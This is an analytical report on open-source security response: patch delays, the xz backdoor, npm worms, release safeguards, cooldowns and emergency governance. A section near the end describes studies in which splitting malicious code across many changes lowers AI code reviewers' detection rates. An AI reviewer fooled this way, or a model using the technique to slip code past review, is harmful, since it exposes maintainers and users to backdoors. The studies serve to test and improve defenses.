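A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a website and drops those that resemble a known attack. Its operator can change the rules in one place for thousands of sites without restarting any of them.

In a test of *REFN* (2025), a system that uses AI to write such filters, ten administrators protected machines by different methods. Patching by hand or with management software took an average of at least 4 days and 22 hours, and each installation interrupted the machine for several minutes, compared with about a second for the automatic filter. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own product, but the difference in interruption alone explains why owners put off patches and accept filters.

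CloudLinux had a rule against the PHP attack in place at 09:08 UTC on October 21, almost five hours before the PHP project released its fix. At 13:07 it added protection against a publicly available attack tool, and at 17:17 it covered further variants of that tool. It needed three versions because each rule targeted requests that somebody had already seen. CloudLinux called the first rule an interim measure because it guarded only the file-upload route, and the flaw was broader than that.

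Someone eventually got past Cloudflare's rules too, after the company invited the public to try, according to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026). Deniz is a web developer whose post also advertises his own server-management tool, but his account is plausible because contestants could keep trying until something worked.

A rule can reveal the flaw it guards against. At 09:26 CloudLinux publicly named the PHP feature that attackers were targeting. This did little harm because the attack pattern was already circulating. If the flaw had still been secret, the notice would have been a better hint than the one Chainguard's staff started from. Suppliers who install rules before release day therefore need to keep them private and describe them only afterwards. Owners should treat a rule as an extra day or two to patch.

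### Early packages and retired versions

Distributions can remove most of their own delay if they get the patch early. Stanley said that the projects he helps coordinate send popular distributions advance copies of their fixes, so the distributions can publish packages together with the advisory. The projects' own releases may follow days or weeks later.

That order favors people who install from a distribution. Anyone who takes the software directly from the project has to apply the patch by hand or wait for a release while attackers read the same patch. The order suits OpenStack, whose users mostly have professional administrators, but it would work badly for a small library if programmers install it straight from the project. Early copies can also leak, and the PHP embargo showed how hard it is to keep close to 100 suppliers to the same hour.

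Owners running a version that the project has retired can upgrade or find somebody who still repairs the old one. PHP's October releases covered only version 8.2 and later, and the project published small source-code patches for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, according to Deniz. CloudLinux had packages for every version from 5.2 to 8.5 within seven hours of the release. Esselbach (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patch* that the package archive sury.org had covered 5.6 to 8.5 within the first hour.

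These repairs protected sites that could not have upgraded in an afternoon. Reclaim moved sites from PHP 8.1 and older to 8.2 and then had to ask their owners to check that everything still worked. But repairing old versions makes it easier to stay on them, and the next flaw will need the same work. For that reason, Reclaim will now remove each PHP version when its official support ends. For a volunteer project, small source patches seem a reasonable compromise in a rare emergency. Regular support for old versions takes up expert time, which PHP was short of in 2024, and companies that profit from old installations can pay for that support.

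### Finding the machines and telling their owners

On release day in October, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Deniz's team patched more than 300 websites in 24 hours and gave much of the credit to a list, prepared beforehand, of the version each server ran. Other administrators spent part of that day making such a list.

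*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organizations to set a target time for installing critical patches on all affected machines and to measure by how much they miss it. They should then ask which of their checks prevent breakdowns and which they keep only out of habit. This is sensible advice for a company with a security department, but it doesn't reach the owner of a forgotten web shop.

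A direct message might persuade operators to patch when news coverage has not. Weeks after Heartbleed was announced, Durumeric and colleagues took some 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable, emailed the operators of about half, and used the rest for comparison. Notified operators patched at a rate nearly 50% higher, which is a large effect for an email. Volunteers can't send these messages because they don't know who runs their software, but national security centers and scanning companies can.

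### Whose delay it is

The table roughly divides the exposure window in the PHP emergency, using Reclaim's dates. It considers two attackers, one who knew of the flaw when the first reports reached PHP on August 11 and one who built an attack from the fix on October 21, the day it came out.

| Reclaim customer | Window for the attacker who knew in August | Window for the attacker who started from the fix |
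|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting, patched October 22 | 72 days | 1 day |
| Container, replaced October 27 | 77 days | 6 days |
| Container still waiting on November 5 | at least 86 days | at least 15 days |

PHP's developers controlled 71 of the days in the middle column, between 83% and 99% of each window, but had no direct control over any of the days in the last column. Both kinds of attacker probably existed, but the second was far more common.

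Maintainers can't protect owners who never update, but they can shorten delays for everyone else by making the update easy to accept. A release that contains only security fixes, like Log4j's version 2.12.2, is easier to accept. An advisory that names a workable stopgap helps people who must wait for a package, and a small patch for a recent retired version saves several suppliers from each writing their own. For a single flaw, this work takes a volunteer team a few hours at most, unless the repair is as large as PHP's.

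## Deciding whom to trust

Several of the delays described so far came from a shortage of trusted people. In 2021 only two people knew how to release Log4j, and one person kept GNOME's security tracker. Such teams could respond faster if more people could accept changes and publish releases, but anyone with those rights could publish malicious code just as quickly. Projects usually grant them only after a long record of good work, and many want a second person to read each change. These habits slow down fixes but protect users from attackers who join a project.

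### The xz backdoor

xz is a program and code library for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with others' help in the 2000s, looked after it as an unpaid hobby. In 2024 a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in that someone plants on purpose. It would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Most of these dates come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

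| Date | Event | Days since Tan's first patch |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless patch | 0 |
| April 22, 2022 | First email complaining that Collin is slow | 175 |
| December 30, 2022 | Tan adds changes to the code directly | 427 |
| March 18, 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time | 505 |
| February 24, 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.0, with the backdoor | 848 |
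| March 9, 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with an altered backdoor | 862 |
| March 28, 2024 | Andres Freund reports the backdoor, and Debian returns to an older version | 881 |
| May 29, 2024 | Collin publishes clean releases | 943 |

Tan's early patches were useful, and Collin had already accepted four when someone called Jigar Kumar complained in April 2022 that another was still waiting. Kumar and a second stranger, Dennis Ens, kept writing for two months. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that Collin should hand the project over. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented both people. By the end of June, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

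Collin does not seem to have been careless. He had eight months of Tan's good work to judge by, and Tan waited another six months before adding changes directly. Slow promotion failed because the attacker was willing to wait. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarizes an industry meeting whose participants thought the weak point was that xz had only one main maintainer, whose trust was easy to win.

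As co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Tan also took over the project's contacts with outsiders. From November 2022, bug reports went to both maintainers, and in March 2023 Tan arranged to receive reports from Google's automated testing service. So when Red Hat's systems began showing errors in March 2024, Tan responded with a supposed fix and a new backdoored release. Tan and another apparently fake account then urged Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions.

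Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on Debian's development edition were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of the backdoor existed only in the release files Tan had built, so anyone who read just the public code would have missed it.

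Freund told Debian and the private linux-distros list on March 28 and published his findings the next day. He skipped the usual private report to the project because its maintainer seemed to be involved, and a report would have warned the attacker.

The backdoor had been public for 33 days and had reached mostly pre-release editions. If it had run half a second faster, the next stable editions might well have included it.

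### Why undoing is quicker than repairing

Tan took 848 days to publish the backdoor, and Debian removed it on the day of Freund's report. A packager who undoes a release reverts to a version that people have already used, so nobody has to write or test new code, or choose between designs as PHP's team did.

Returning to an older version works only when the problem is recent. Log4j's dangerous feature dated from 2013, so a version from before then would have lacked eight years of other repairs.

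Reverting quickly to an older release still requires trusting that release. Debian went back to version 5.4.5, which dated from Tan's involvement in the project, since Collin's own last release before the attack was 5.4.1. On the public mailing list, Anthony Liguori wrote that he would trust nothing from the project's website, including older files, because the attacker could have altered and re-signed them. Debian shut down its build machines on March 30 and rebuilt them in case the backdoor had spread there. Collin then reviewed the project's history by hand and took two months to publish clean releases.

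### Attacks that spread by themselves

Since 2025 other attackers have stolen release rights instead of earning them. They mostly target registries, the sites where programmers publish libraries for other programmers' tools to download. On npm, the JavaScript registry, a new version is available worldwide within seconds, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Debian's users, by contrast, get a new version only after a packager has prepared it.

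An npm worm runs when a programmer installs an infected package. It steals their passwords and access tokens and uses them to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages. The best-known is Shai-Hulud. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of it on September 14, 2025, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that showed the worm's known traits, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), nine days after GitHub learned of the worm.

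A second version of the Shai-Hulud worm in November exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under 24 hours, according to CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*. It eventually infected 796 packages (Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025)). In May 2026, copycats appeared days after a criminal group published the worm's source code, according to TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain*.

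That month attackers also abused the automated release system of TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, to publish 84 infected versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, partly because the malware broke some tests. The maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, and npm removed them that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

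The ChainDrop worm of August 4, 2026 reached about ten times as many packages. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) traces it to the GitHub account of one maintainer, whose most popular package had more than 150 million downloads a week. The worm first appeared in eleven of his packages, then infected 433 more by 13:20 UTC, or about two a minute. Counts of infected versions range from about 1,300 in CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) to 2,212 recorded by Likhith's company.

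| | xz | TanStack | ChainDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got release rights | 17 months of contributions | abuse of the project's release system | stolen GitHub account |
| First bad release to first alarm | 33 days | about 20 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Removal | Debian, on the day of the report | npm, that evening | npm, from 64 minutes after the first release |

npm's response to ChainDrop was quick for people and still too slow for a worm. At 10:39 UTC, as npm began removing the first packages, the worm was spreading into two more groups that together had 152. Two infected packages were still on offer at 18:10. Removing a package also does not recover what the worm has stolen. Every programmer who installed one had to replace their passwords and tokens, a step that most website owners skipped after Heartbleed.

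A registry can block known malware automatically, but such scanning is unreliable. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found that four npm releases had passed npm's scanning with a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

### Requiring two people

A project can require two people to approve every release, so that one stolen account or hostile maintainer cannot publish a malicious release alone, but then two people have to be available. Suppose that each person with release rights has a 1% chance per year of turning hostile or losing control of their account, and a 50% chance of being reachable on the day of an emergency, and that these chances are independent.

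| People with release rights | One approval: chance that an attacker can release | One approval: chance that enough people are reachable | Two approvals: chance that an attacker can release | Two approvals: chance that enough people are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 75% | 0.01% | 25% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 97% | 0.1% | 81% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% | 0.4% | 99% |

If releases need only one approval, each person added makes the team easier to reach but also easier to attack. A team of ten that requires two approvals is both safer and easier to reach than a team of two whose members can each release alone. A project can therefore give more people access if it adds the second approval at the same time. Requiring two approvals works badly for a team of two, like Log4j's pair of active maintainers, which could need an emergency exception.

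The table assumes that the second person would notice something wrong, which the history of xz gives reason to doubt. In February 2024 a change with a tiny typo switched off one of the program's protections, and the code archive lists Collin as having accepted it. According to the timeline, he probably missed the typo. A tired maintainer who approves a trusted colleague's work adds less protection than the arithmetic suggests. The chances are also not independent, since one worm can take over several maintainers' accounts in a morning.

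npm introduced a related safeguard, staged publishing, in May 2026. According to GitHub, a new version then waits until someone approves it with a second proof of identity. The approver can be the same person who prepared the release, so this protects against a stolen account and not against someone like Tan. It would probably have stopped ChainDrop's first eleven packages, because the attacker had a GitHub account and seems not to have had the maintainer's npm login. But projects have to opt in.

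Since June 2026 npm has locked the accounts of its most important publishers for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to object to a takeover. But a maintainer who loses a phone during an emergency and has to use a recovery code may be unable to publish a fix for three days, unless a colleague also has release rights.

### Tying releases to a known build system

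Maintainers used to give their build systems a long-lasting token for publishing new versions, and worms searched for these tokens. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from one named build process in the project's code repository and gives that process a short-lived permission each time. The Python registry introduced this in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. The registry can also publish a signed record, called provenance, of which code the build system used.

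Automated publishing is one of the few safeguards that can save time, because a maintainer no longer needs the right computer and keys to make a release. That requirement was part of Log4j's problem in 2021. Automated publishing also makes some attacks visible. When attackers published bad versions of the JavaScript library axios by hand in March 2026, the missing provenance revealed the attack.

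ChainDrop's first eleven packages had valid provenance. The attacker used the maintainer's account to change the code, then let the project's normal process build and publish it. Provenance shows which code a system built but "cannot prove the commit was authorized", as Likhith puts it. Datadog's *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reports that at 09:08, 27 minutes before the first infected release, a comment from the maintainer's account warned others not to publish anything until someone had investigated. Datadog does not identify who wrote it.

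The case for provenance is stronger for the other 433 packages. The worm published most of them directly with stolen tokens, which leaves no provenance record, and Microsoft found that many had no matching change in the public code. A registry that refused releases without provenance would probably have stopped most of them, largely confining the attack to one maintainer's packages, although those were the most popular.

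npm is also removing the opening that these worms used most. Version 12 of its installation tool no longer runs a package's own scripts during installation unless the user allows them. Some legitimate packages need such scripts, so their users have to approve them once, but urgent fixes reach everyone else as quickly as before.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if everyone who builds the same code gets identical files. Anyone can then rebuild a release and compare it with the published one. For xz, this comparison would have found a file that differed from the public code. The difference might not have raised suspicion, because release files often contain extra material that tools generate. The comparison is useful only if the project can reproduce this material. Tan knew about reproducible builds, since the second patch Tan sent in 2021 fixed a problem with them.

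On March 28, 2024, Arch Linux began building xz from the public code instead of the release files. This forces an attacker to put everything where others can read it. But most of the xz backdoor was already in the public code, hidden in files that looked like test data. ChainDrop's first malicious changes were public too, so reproducible builds help only if somebody reads the code.

They add little delay in an emergency, because a project can publish a fix at once and outsiders can do the comparison that confirms it the same evening.

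### Waiting before installing

Users can also protect themselves with a cooldown, which means waiting until a new version has been public for a few days so that others have time to notice an attack. Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, argued that registries usually remove malicious packages within hours. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the window for attack was less than a week. Five JavaScript tools added cooldowns within six months, and in July 2026 Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's libraries, made a three-day wait its default. Other waits range from two hours, for automatic extension updates in Microsoft's VS Code editor, to 21 days, for automatic upgrades by the security company Snyk.

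A one-day wait before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid TanStack's infected versions, but waiting does much less against a patient attacker. Anyone who waited seven days to adopt xz 5.6.0 would still have installed it 26 days before Freund reported the backdoor. Debian normally holds new packages in its unstable edition for two to ten days, and the backdoored xz passed through in six. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023.

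Some critics also find the idea unfair. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who wait rely on others to install first and suffer the damage, and that the method fails if everyone waits. This objection only partly applies to the recent worms, because security companies scan new packages within minutes, whether or not anybody installs them. It applies better to xz, where Freund found the backdoor because he was running Debian's unstable edition. If everyone had waited, nobody would have noticed the slow logins.

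A waiting period before installing new versions delays security fixes as well as malicious code, so anyone who would have updated at once stays exposed to unfixed flaws for the full length of the wait. Suppose a company installs 500 new library versions a year, one in 10,000 is malicious, and a seven-day wait avoids 80% of those. The wait then prevents 500 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.04 infections a year. If two of the 500 versions are urgent fixes, it also leaves the company exposed for 14 extra days. Assuming that infections and break-ins do equal damage, the wait does more harm than good once the daily chance of a break-in through an unfixed flaw exceeds 0.04/14, or about 0.3%. For a flaw like React2Shell, the chance could easily be higher.

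Most tools therefore let urgent fixes skip the waiting period. Dependabot and Hex, the Elixir package manager, skip it when a published advisory covers the version in use. Ruby's Bundler lets the user set the wait to zero for one update. Several JavaScript tools keep a list of exempt packages. These lists are risky because people will put the packages they trust most on them, and ChainDrop started with packages of that kind.

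An exemption that depends on an advisory cannot apply until the advisory is published. If a project releases a fix on Monday and publishes the advisory a week later, a three-day wait delays the fix until Thursday, because tools cannot identify it as urgent. Projects that hide the purpose of their fixes, as some of Apache's do, therefore delay those fixes for careful users. Publishing the advisory with the release avoids this delay.

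*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) compares how quickly Java projects adopted security fixes. Projects that had set up Dependabot to propose every new version adopted fixes a median of 10 days after release. Those with signs of Dependabot security updates, which open only after an advisory, took 73 days, and those with no sign of Dependabot took 111. The 10-day figure comes from only 142 cases, and teams that set up frequent updates are probably more diligent anyway, which would explain part of the gap. But the gap is still large compared with a three-day wait, so a team that accepts every new version after three days will usually be safer than one that waits for warnings.

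An attacker who controls a project could also abuse the exemption by presenting a bad release as an urgent fix. The tools are safer if somebody outside the project has checked the advisory first, but GitHub's reviews took weeks for some PHP-related reports in 2026, longer than any of the usual waits.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes cooldowns, which are deliberate waits before updating, from delays caused by neglect. It cites earlier work by Cox and colleagues that linked outdated libraries to greater security risk. A team that already updates months late gains almost nothing from a cooldown.

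### Would an AI reviewer catch a patient attacker?

AI models can read every change without getting tired, as Collin did. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 compared built copies of xz from before and after the backdoor. The model summarized 79 changed functions, ranked the malicious ones among the five most suspicious, and judged the new version malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged it harmless when it worked from its own summaries. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but the backdoor was already famous, so the model may have learned about it from its training data.

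Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested AI reviewers on attacks the reviewers could not have read about. They built 208 working attacks on ten real projects and divided each into two to eight changes that looked harmless on their own. Three reviewing tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, then examined the changes in six combinations of tool and model. Dividing an attack changed the detection rate by at most five percentage points. The tools caught 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed one change at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed a long series of changes together. So giving a model more of a project's history does not by itself help it recognize an attack spread over several changes.

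Even the lower rates might discourage someone like Tan. If a reviewer catches 55% of attempts, and a caught attacker has to start again under a new name, one success takes an average of 1/0.45, or about 2.2, attempts. At 848 days each, that is more than five years of work. At a 20% detection rate, it is just under three years. These estimates optimistically assume that a warning ends the attack. Participants at the 2025 industry meeting found it hard to tell a malicious change from an honest mistake, so a patient contributor could thank the reviewer, fix the problem and try again later.

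The tests also differ from xz in that nearly all of the attacks were in Python code and none were hidden only in the release files.

Another kind of automated check runs the software instead of reading it. The tool in *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) feeds a new version thousands of inputs for ten minutes and raises an alarm if it does something unexpected given both its normal tests and the previous version. It caught an average of 90% of the malicious changes and 83% of the malicious releases. The researchers think it would have stopped three real attacks, including one in 2021 on PHP's code archive, but not the one on xz. The xz backdoor became active only inside a separate program that handles logins, so it is hard to trigger by testing xz alone.

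The tool's false alarm rate was 0.2% for single changes and 4.3% for whole releases. If a distribution checked 1,000 new releases and one was malicious, it could expect about 43 false alarms and would have an 83% chance of catching the malicious release. Reviewing the alarms would be manageable because the tool usually narrows each one to fewer than a dozen lines of code. Using the tool would add only ten minutes to an urgent release.

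Somebody has to receive the warnings from any tool a project uses. In xz, reports from Google's testing service went to Tan, and an AI reviewer set up by the project could have reported to the same address. A distribution can run the tool itself before accepting a new version, so its packagers see the result even if the upstream maintainer is the attacker.

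## Emergency powers and paid security teams

Requiring two approvals protects users from a hostile maintainer, but a project must also decide who may give them when a fix is urgent. Some projects grant emergency authority in advance, which lets a few people decide on and release a fix without the usual debate or waiting period. Someone still needs time to write and test the fix, so several foundations have also begun paying people to do security work.

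### Who may act quickly

The Apache Software Foundation has no special emergency power, because its ordinary rules already allow fast releases. Its *Release Policy* requires three votes in favor from a project's managing committee for every release, but only recommends the usual 72-hour wait. Before voting in favor, each member must download the source code, build it and test it on their own machine. A project that departs from the policy must tell the foundation's board.

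On December 23, 2021, two weeks after Log4Shell became public, developers at the Apache Software Foundation were discussing whether it needed a common process for such crises. Mark, who works on the web server Tomcat, replied that the foundation had one and that it was deliberately flexible. Once a team had agreed on a fix, he expected most projects could add it to the code, release it and announce it in less than an hour. For extreme cases, the foundation suggests that a project's committee first vote and prepare the release files in private, so that it can responsibly shorten the public vote.

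Agreeing on a fix is the slow part, and Apache's veto on code changes has no emergency exception. A veto needs a technical reason, but hurried fixes usually have a drawback that an objector can cite. Each of the three fixes PHP's team considered in 2024 would have given an objector a valid reason.

The Apache Software Foundation can also step in when a project does not respond at all. Its security team, which the foundation says acts with the board's authority, first asks publicly for volunteers. If that fails, it holds a roll call in which committee members must commit to a plan with deadlines. If that fails too, it starts to retire the project. The foundation designed these steps for long neglect, and they come too late for a flaw that attackers are already using.

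Debian assigns urgent security fixes to a named security team. Ordinarily, a developer who wants to fix someone else's package may have to give its maintainer up to ten days to object. The security team can publish a corrected package without that wait, and other developers need its permission to put anything in the security archive. The team decides which flaws deserve an immediate update. Nobody seems to review those decisions routinely, although Debian's constitution lets its developers overturn most decisions in a general vote. The risk is smaller than it would be upstream because the team controls only Debian's own copies of the software, so a bad fix doesn't reach people who get the program elsewhere.

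Kubernetes, which companies use to run programs across many machines, has a committee for responding to security flaws. An early security release was painful because the project had no written process or response team, so a group of developers spent about eight weeks drafting a process. Normal releases happen entirely in public, but a security release has to move faster and keep the details from attackers until users can get the fix (Kubernetes, 2017). The response team quickly chooses one leader, who coordinates the work and deals with the person who reported the flaw and the wider community.

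That team is now the Security Response Committee. Kubernetes says the committee's members analyze each report within three working days, which starts the release process. The committee negotiates the publication date with the reporter. The project's reward program for reporters allows anything from immediate publication, for flaws already known, to a delay of months, for flaws whose repair would break existing behavior.

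Kubernetes' *Security Response* lists the ten members of the project's security committee, two each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and one each from four other companies. The committee does not set the terms of its power alone. Kubernetes' *SIG Security Charter* describes a separate public group that helps define when the private process applies and how to rate flaws. A steering committee oversees the whole project, and Kubernetes' *Committees* describes bodies such as the security committee as holding "specific delegated authority".

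etcd, the database in which Kubernetes stores its settings, has more exact rules. Under etcd's *Security Release Process*, the team may slow down for holidays or a shortage of developers if a flaw scores below about 4 out of 10 or the risk seems low. A security committee has the final say on severity, because its members consider the scoring system convenient but imperfect. The release should follow within 1 to 21 days of disclosure, and a retrospective within three days after that.

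PHP's security team had no comparable rule in 2024, so no deadline or outside body could force a choice among the three fixes.

| Project | Who may act quickly | Trigger | Review afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache projects | Three or more committee members, if they outnumber those against | The project's own judgment | The board hears of departures from the release policy |
| Debian | A named security team | The team's own judgment | None that is routine; a general vote can overturn most decisions |
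| Kubernetes | A committee of ten | A report that the committee has analyzed | A steering committee oversees the committee |
| etcd | A security committee | A score of about 4 or more, or the committee's judgment | A retrospective within three days of release |
| PHP in 2024 | Nobody without consensus | None | The Foundation's public account, two years later |

### The parts of a fast-track rule

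None of these projects has a complete rule for what to do when the people with authority cannot agree, as happened at PHP. A project could build one from the rules above and from proposals such as Karwasz's plan for Log4j. An Apache project could adopt its own version, since the Apache Software Foundation lets projects use a different security process if they ask for advice and document the process publicly. The values in this example would suit a team of about seven.

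| Part | Example | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity trigger | A stranger could take over a machine that uses common settings | etcd's score of about 4 |
| Small named group | Five people, two of whom must approve a release | Kubernetes' committee |
| Time limit on debate | 72 hours after the team confirms the flaw | Karwasz's limit of five or six days |
| Default if nobody agrees | Release a fallback fix written on the first day | Karwasz's fallback patch |
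| Expiry | Seven days, after which the full team must renew the power | None of the five projects |
| Public review | Within three days of release | etcd's retrospective |

Such a rule can go wrong if the group mistakes an ordinary flaw for an emergency, or if an attacker controls a member's account.

A trigger based only on severity scores would produce many false emergencies. The kernel's developers published scores of 7.1 or higher for 168 flaws on the day they scored Copy Fail. PHP's November release fixed seven critical flaws, but all of them needed unusual settings or an uncommon setup. PHP had drawn this distinction well in October, when it left the third PHP2Shell flaw for a routine release. A trigger based on what a stranger can do to a normally configured machine would be activated much less often. curl, for instance, had only two flaws above medium severity in about five years.

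But in 2024 PHP's flaw would not have met a trigger that requires a working attack, because nobody had one. The rule therefore needs a second trigger based on age. If a flaw could in theory let a stranger take over a machine and remains unfixed after 90 days, the same clock starts. The team would then have had to choose a fix for PHP's flaw in 2025 at the latest.

Requiring more people to agree that there is an emergency reduces false alarms but causes the team to miss more real emergencies. Suppose that each member mistakes an ordinary flaw for an emergency 10% of the time, overlooks a real emergency 10% of the time, and judges independently. If two particular members must both agree, they raise a false alarm for 1% of ordinary flaws but miss 19% of real emergencies. It is better to let any one member start the emergency process and require two to approve the release. A false alarm then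 leads to a few days of hurried discussion, and an attacker with one stolen account can start the process but cannot publish a release.

Two approvals protect users less if both approvers work for the same company, because one break-in or one instruction from a manager could affect both. A committee like that of Kubernetes could easily require the two approvers to have different employers. Its ten members form 45 possible pairs, and only three share an employer.

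Publishing the names of an emergency group's members helps users hold the group to account but also shows attackers whom to target. In 2021 somebody put malicious changes into PHP's code repository under the names of two prominent developers. PHP's developers caught the changes before they entered any release branch, according to Laravel News' *Postmortem of PHP Core compromise continues*, and then considered requiring two-factor login and cryptographic signatures. A project should require both before it names an emergency group.

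A time limit on debate is harmful if the emergency is false, because fewer people review the patch. In the earlier example, seven reviewers who each had a 20% chance of noticing a hidden mistake together caught it 79% of the time. If only three can look before the deadline, they catch it 49% of the time. An attacker inside the team could exploit this by proposing an urgent change when the careful reviewers are asleep or on holiday. The rule should also set a minimum review time, such as 12 hours, which the group can waive only when attacks have begun.

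A default action takes effect when time runs out. In 2024 PHP's default was to release nothing, and nobody had to justify it. Karwasz would instead release a patch that removes the dangerous feature. If the emergency turns out to be false, people who rely on the feature lose it for no reason, so the project should be able to restore it in the next release. An attacker gains little from a default that only deletes code, but would gain much more from one that releases whichever new patch is ready. For a flaw like PHP2Shell, with no single feature to remove, the team could release the fix that the fewest members reject.

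This choice seems easier for volunteers if they agree which harms users must accept before they face a specific patch. PHP's *policy release process update* proposed letting a patch release, which normally contains only small fixes, break compatibility with compiled extensions if a high-severity flaw requires it. The exception needed a two-thirds majority. Jakub, who ran the vote, reported 15 in favor, none against and 4 abstentions in December 2025. The deadlock over the 2024 flaw still lasted nearly eight more months.

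Because the power expires, it cannot become permanent by default. Seven days would be enough for most flaws, but PHP took 71 days to release its fix for PHP2Shell, so the full team would have had to renew the power ten times. Each renewal would have been a chance to ask whether the flaw was still urgent and the work was on track. An expiry date does almost nothing against a stolen account, because an attacker needs only minutes. TanStack's attackers published 84 infected versions in six minutes.

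The public review should cover every use of the power, including false alarms, or maintainers cannot tell whether they invoke it too readily. Three days is enough to describe who decided what and when, but it may not be enough to find a deliberate backdoor, since the one in xz went unnoticed for 33 days. At least one reviewer from outside the group should rebuild the release from the public code and compare the result with the published files.

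The Apache Software Foundation is skeptical of such rules. It warns in its voting guide that people who want to avoid conflict look for a substitute, such as somebody in charge, a rule or a process, and that none of these replaces the hard work of resolving the disagreement. That is good advice for most decisions, and a team that used the fast track every month would probably lose members. But the foundation also lists stagnation as a poor substitute, and PHP's team stagnated in 2024 without any rule. A fast-track rule limits how long users have to wait while the team works out its disagreement.

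### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

Written emergency powers are of little use to a team that has no time to use them. When Heartbleed became public in April 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that managed the project's money, wrote that month that the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. The rest of its income came from consulting and support contracts, and the total had never exceeded $1 million in a year. He thought the project needed at least six full-time developers. Within a week, the publicity brought in about 200 donations totaling some $9,000.

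Companies that depended on OpenSSL gave much more. Thirteen of them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new Linux Foundation program, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The pledges came to $3.9 million for all the projects the program would support. In late May 2014 the program agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code.

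OpenSSL also changed how it made decisions. In September 2014 it published a security policy that sorted flaws by severity, aimed to keep serious ones private for no more than a month, and called for notifying distributions in advance. The team grew to more than a dozen members. In 2017 the project adopted bylaws that gave control to a management committee that decided by vote. In 2024 it replaced the committee with two organizations, a foundation for non-commercial users and a corporation for paying customers, each with its own board.

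Funding probably explains less of OpenSSL's early improvement than people assume. On June 2, 2014, only days after the two paid posts were announced, OpenSSL gave distributions ample notice of its next serious flaws. The team had changed how it notified them because of what it learned from Heartbleed. Paid developers matter more for slow work such as reviewing old code, repairing tests and answering reports.

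### PHP's paid security team

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced new funding for open-source security. Alpha-Omega, a grant program that Google and Microsoft started in 2022 with $5 million, manages the money with the Open Source Security Foundation. In May the PHP Foundation used a grant from Alpha-Omega to create its Ecosystem Security Team. The grant pays for one full-time post for six months, and the holder must also plan how the work will continue afterward. The PHP Foundation's board voted unanimously to offer the post to Dusch, who had helped manage the release of PHP 8.5. The Drupal Association, which supports a website system written in PHP, received a similar grant.

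The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) gives Dusch's first results. The team scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages, spoke to 35 maintainers and reported hundreds of possible flaws. Nearly 100 public fixes followed. Dusch counted an identical fix across about 200 repositories as one to avoid inflating the total. He and engineers in similar roles for other programming languages also worked on Scrutineer, a shared tool that scans projects in isolated environments and produces reports in a standard format.

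Dusch had been unsure how many projects would ask for help with incoming reports, and few did. Maintainers told him that the reports had improved and that their own AI tools could check them. They needed him mainly for complex flaws that the available models could not or would not help reproduce. However, he had little time in that first month for PHP itself, whose reports were harder to assess than those for ordinary packages.

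The team grew over the summer. Daubois joined the Foundation in July to work on security reports. Barron (2026) announced a second short-term post under the same grant in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*. Scherzer took over reports of real weaknesses that are not vulnerabilities. Fixing these weaknesses also keeps other people from reporting them again.

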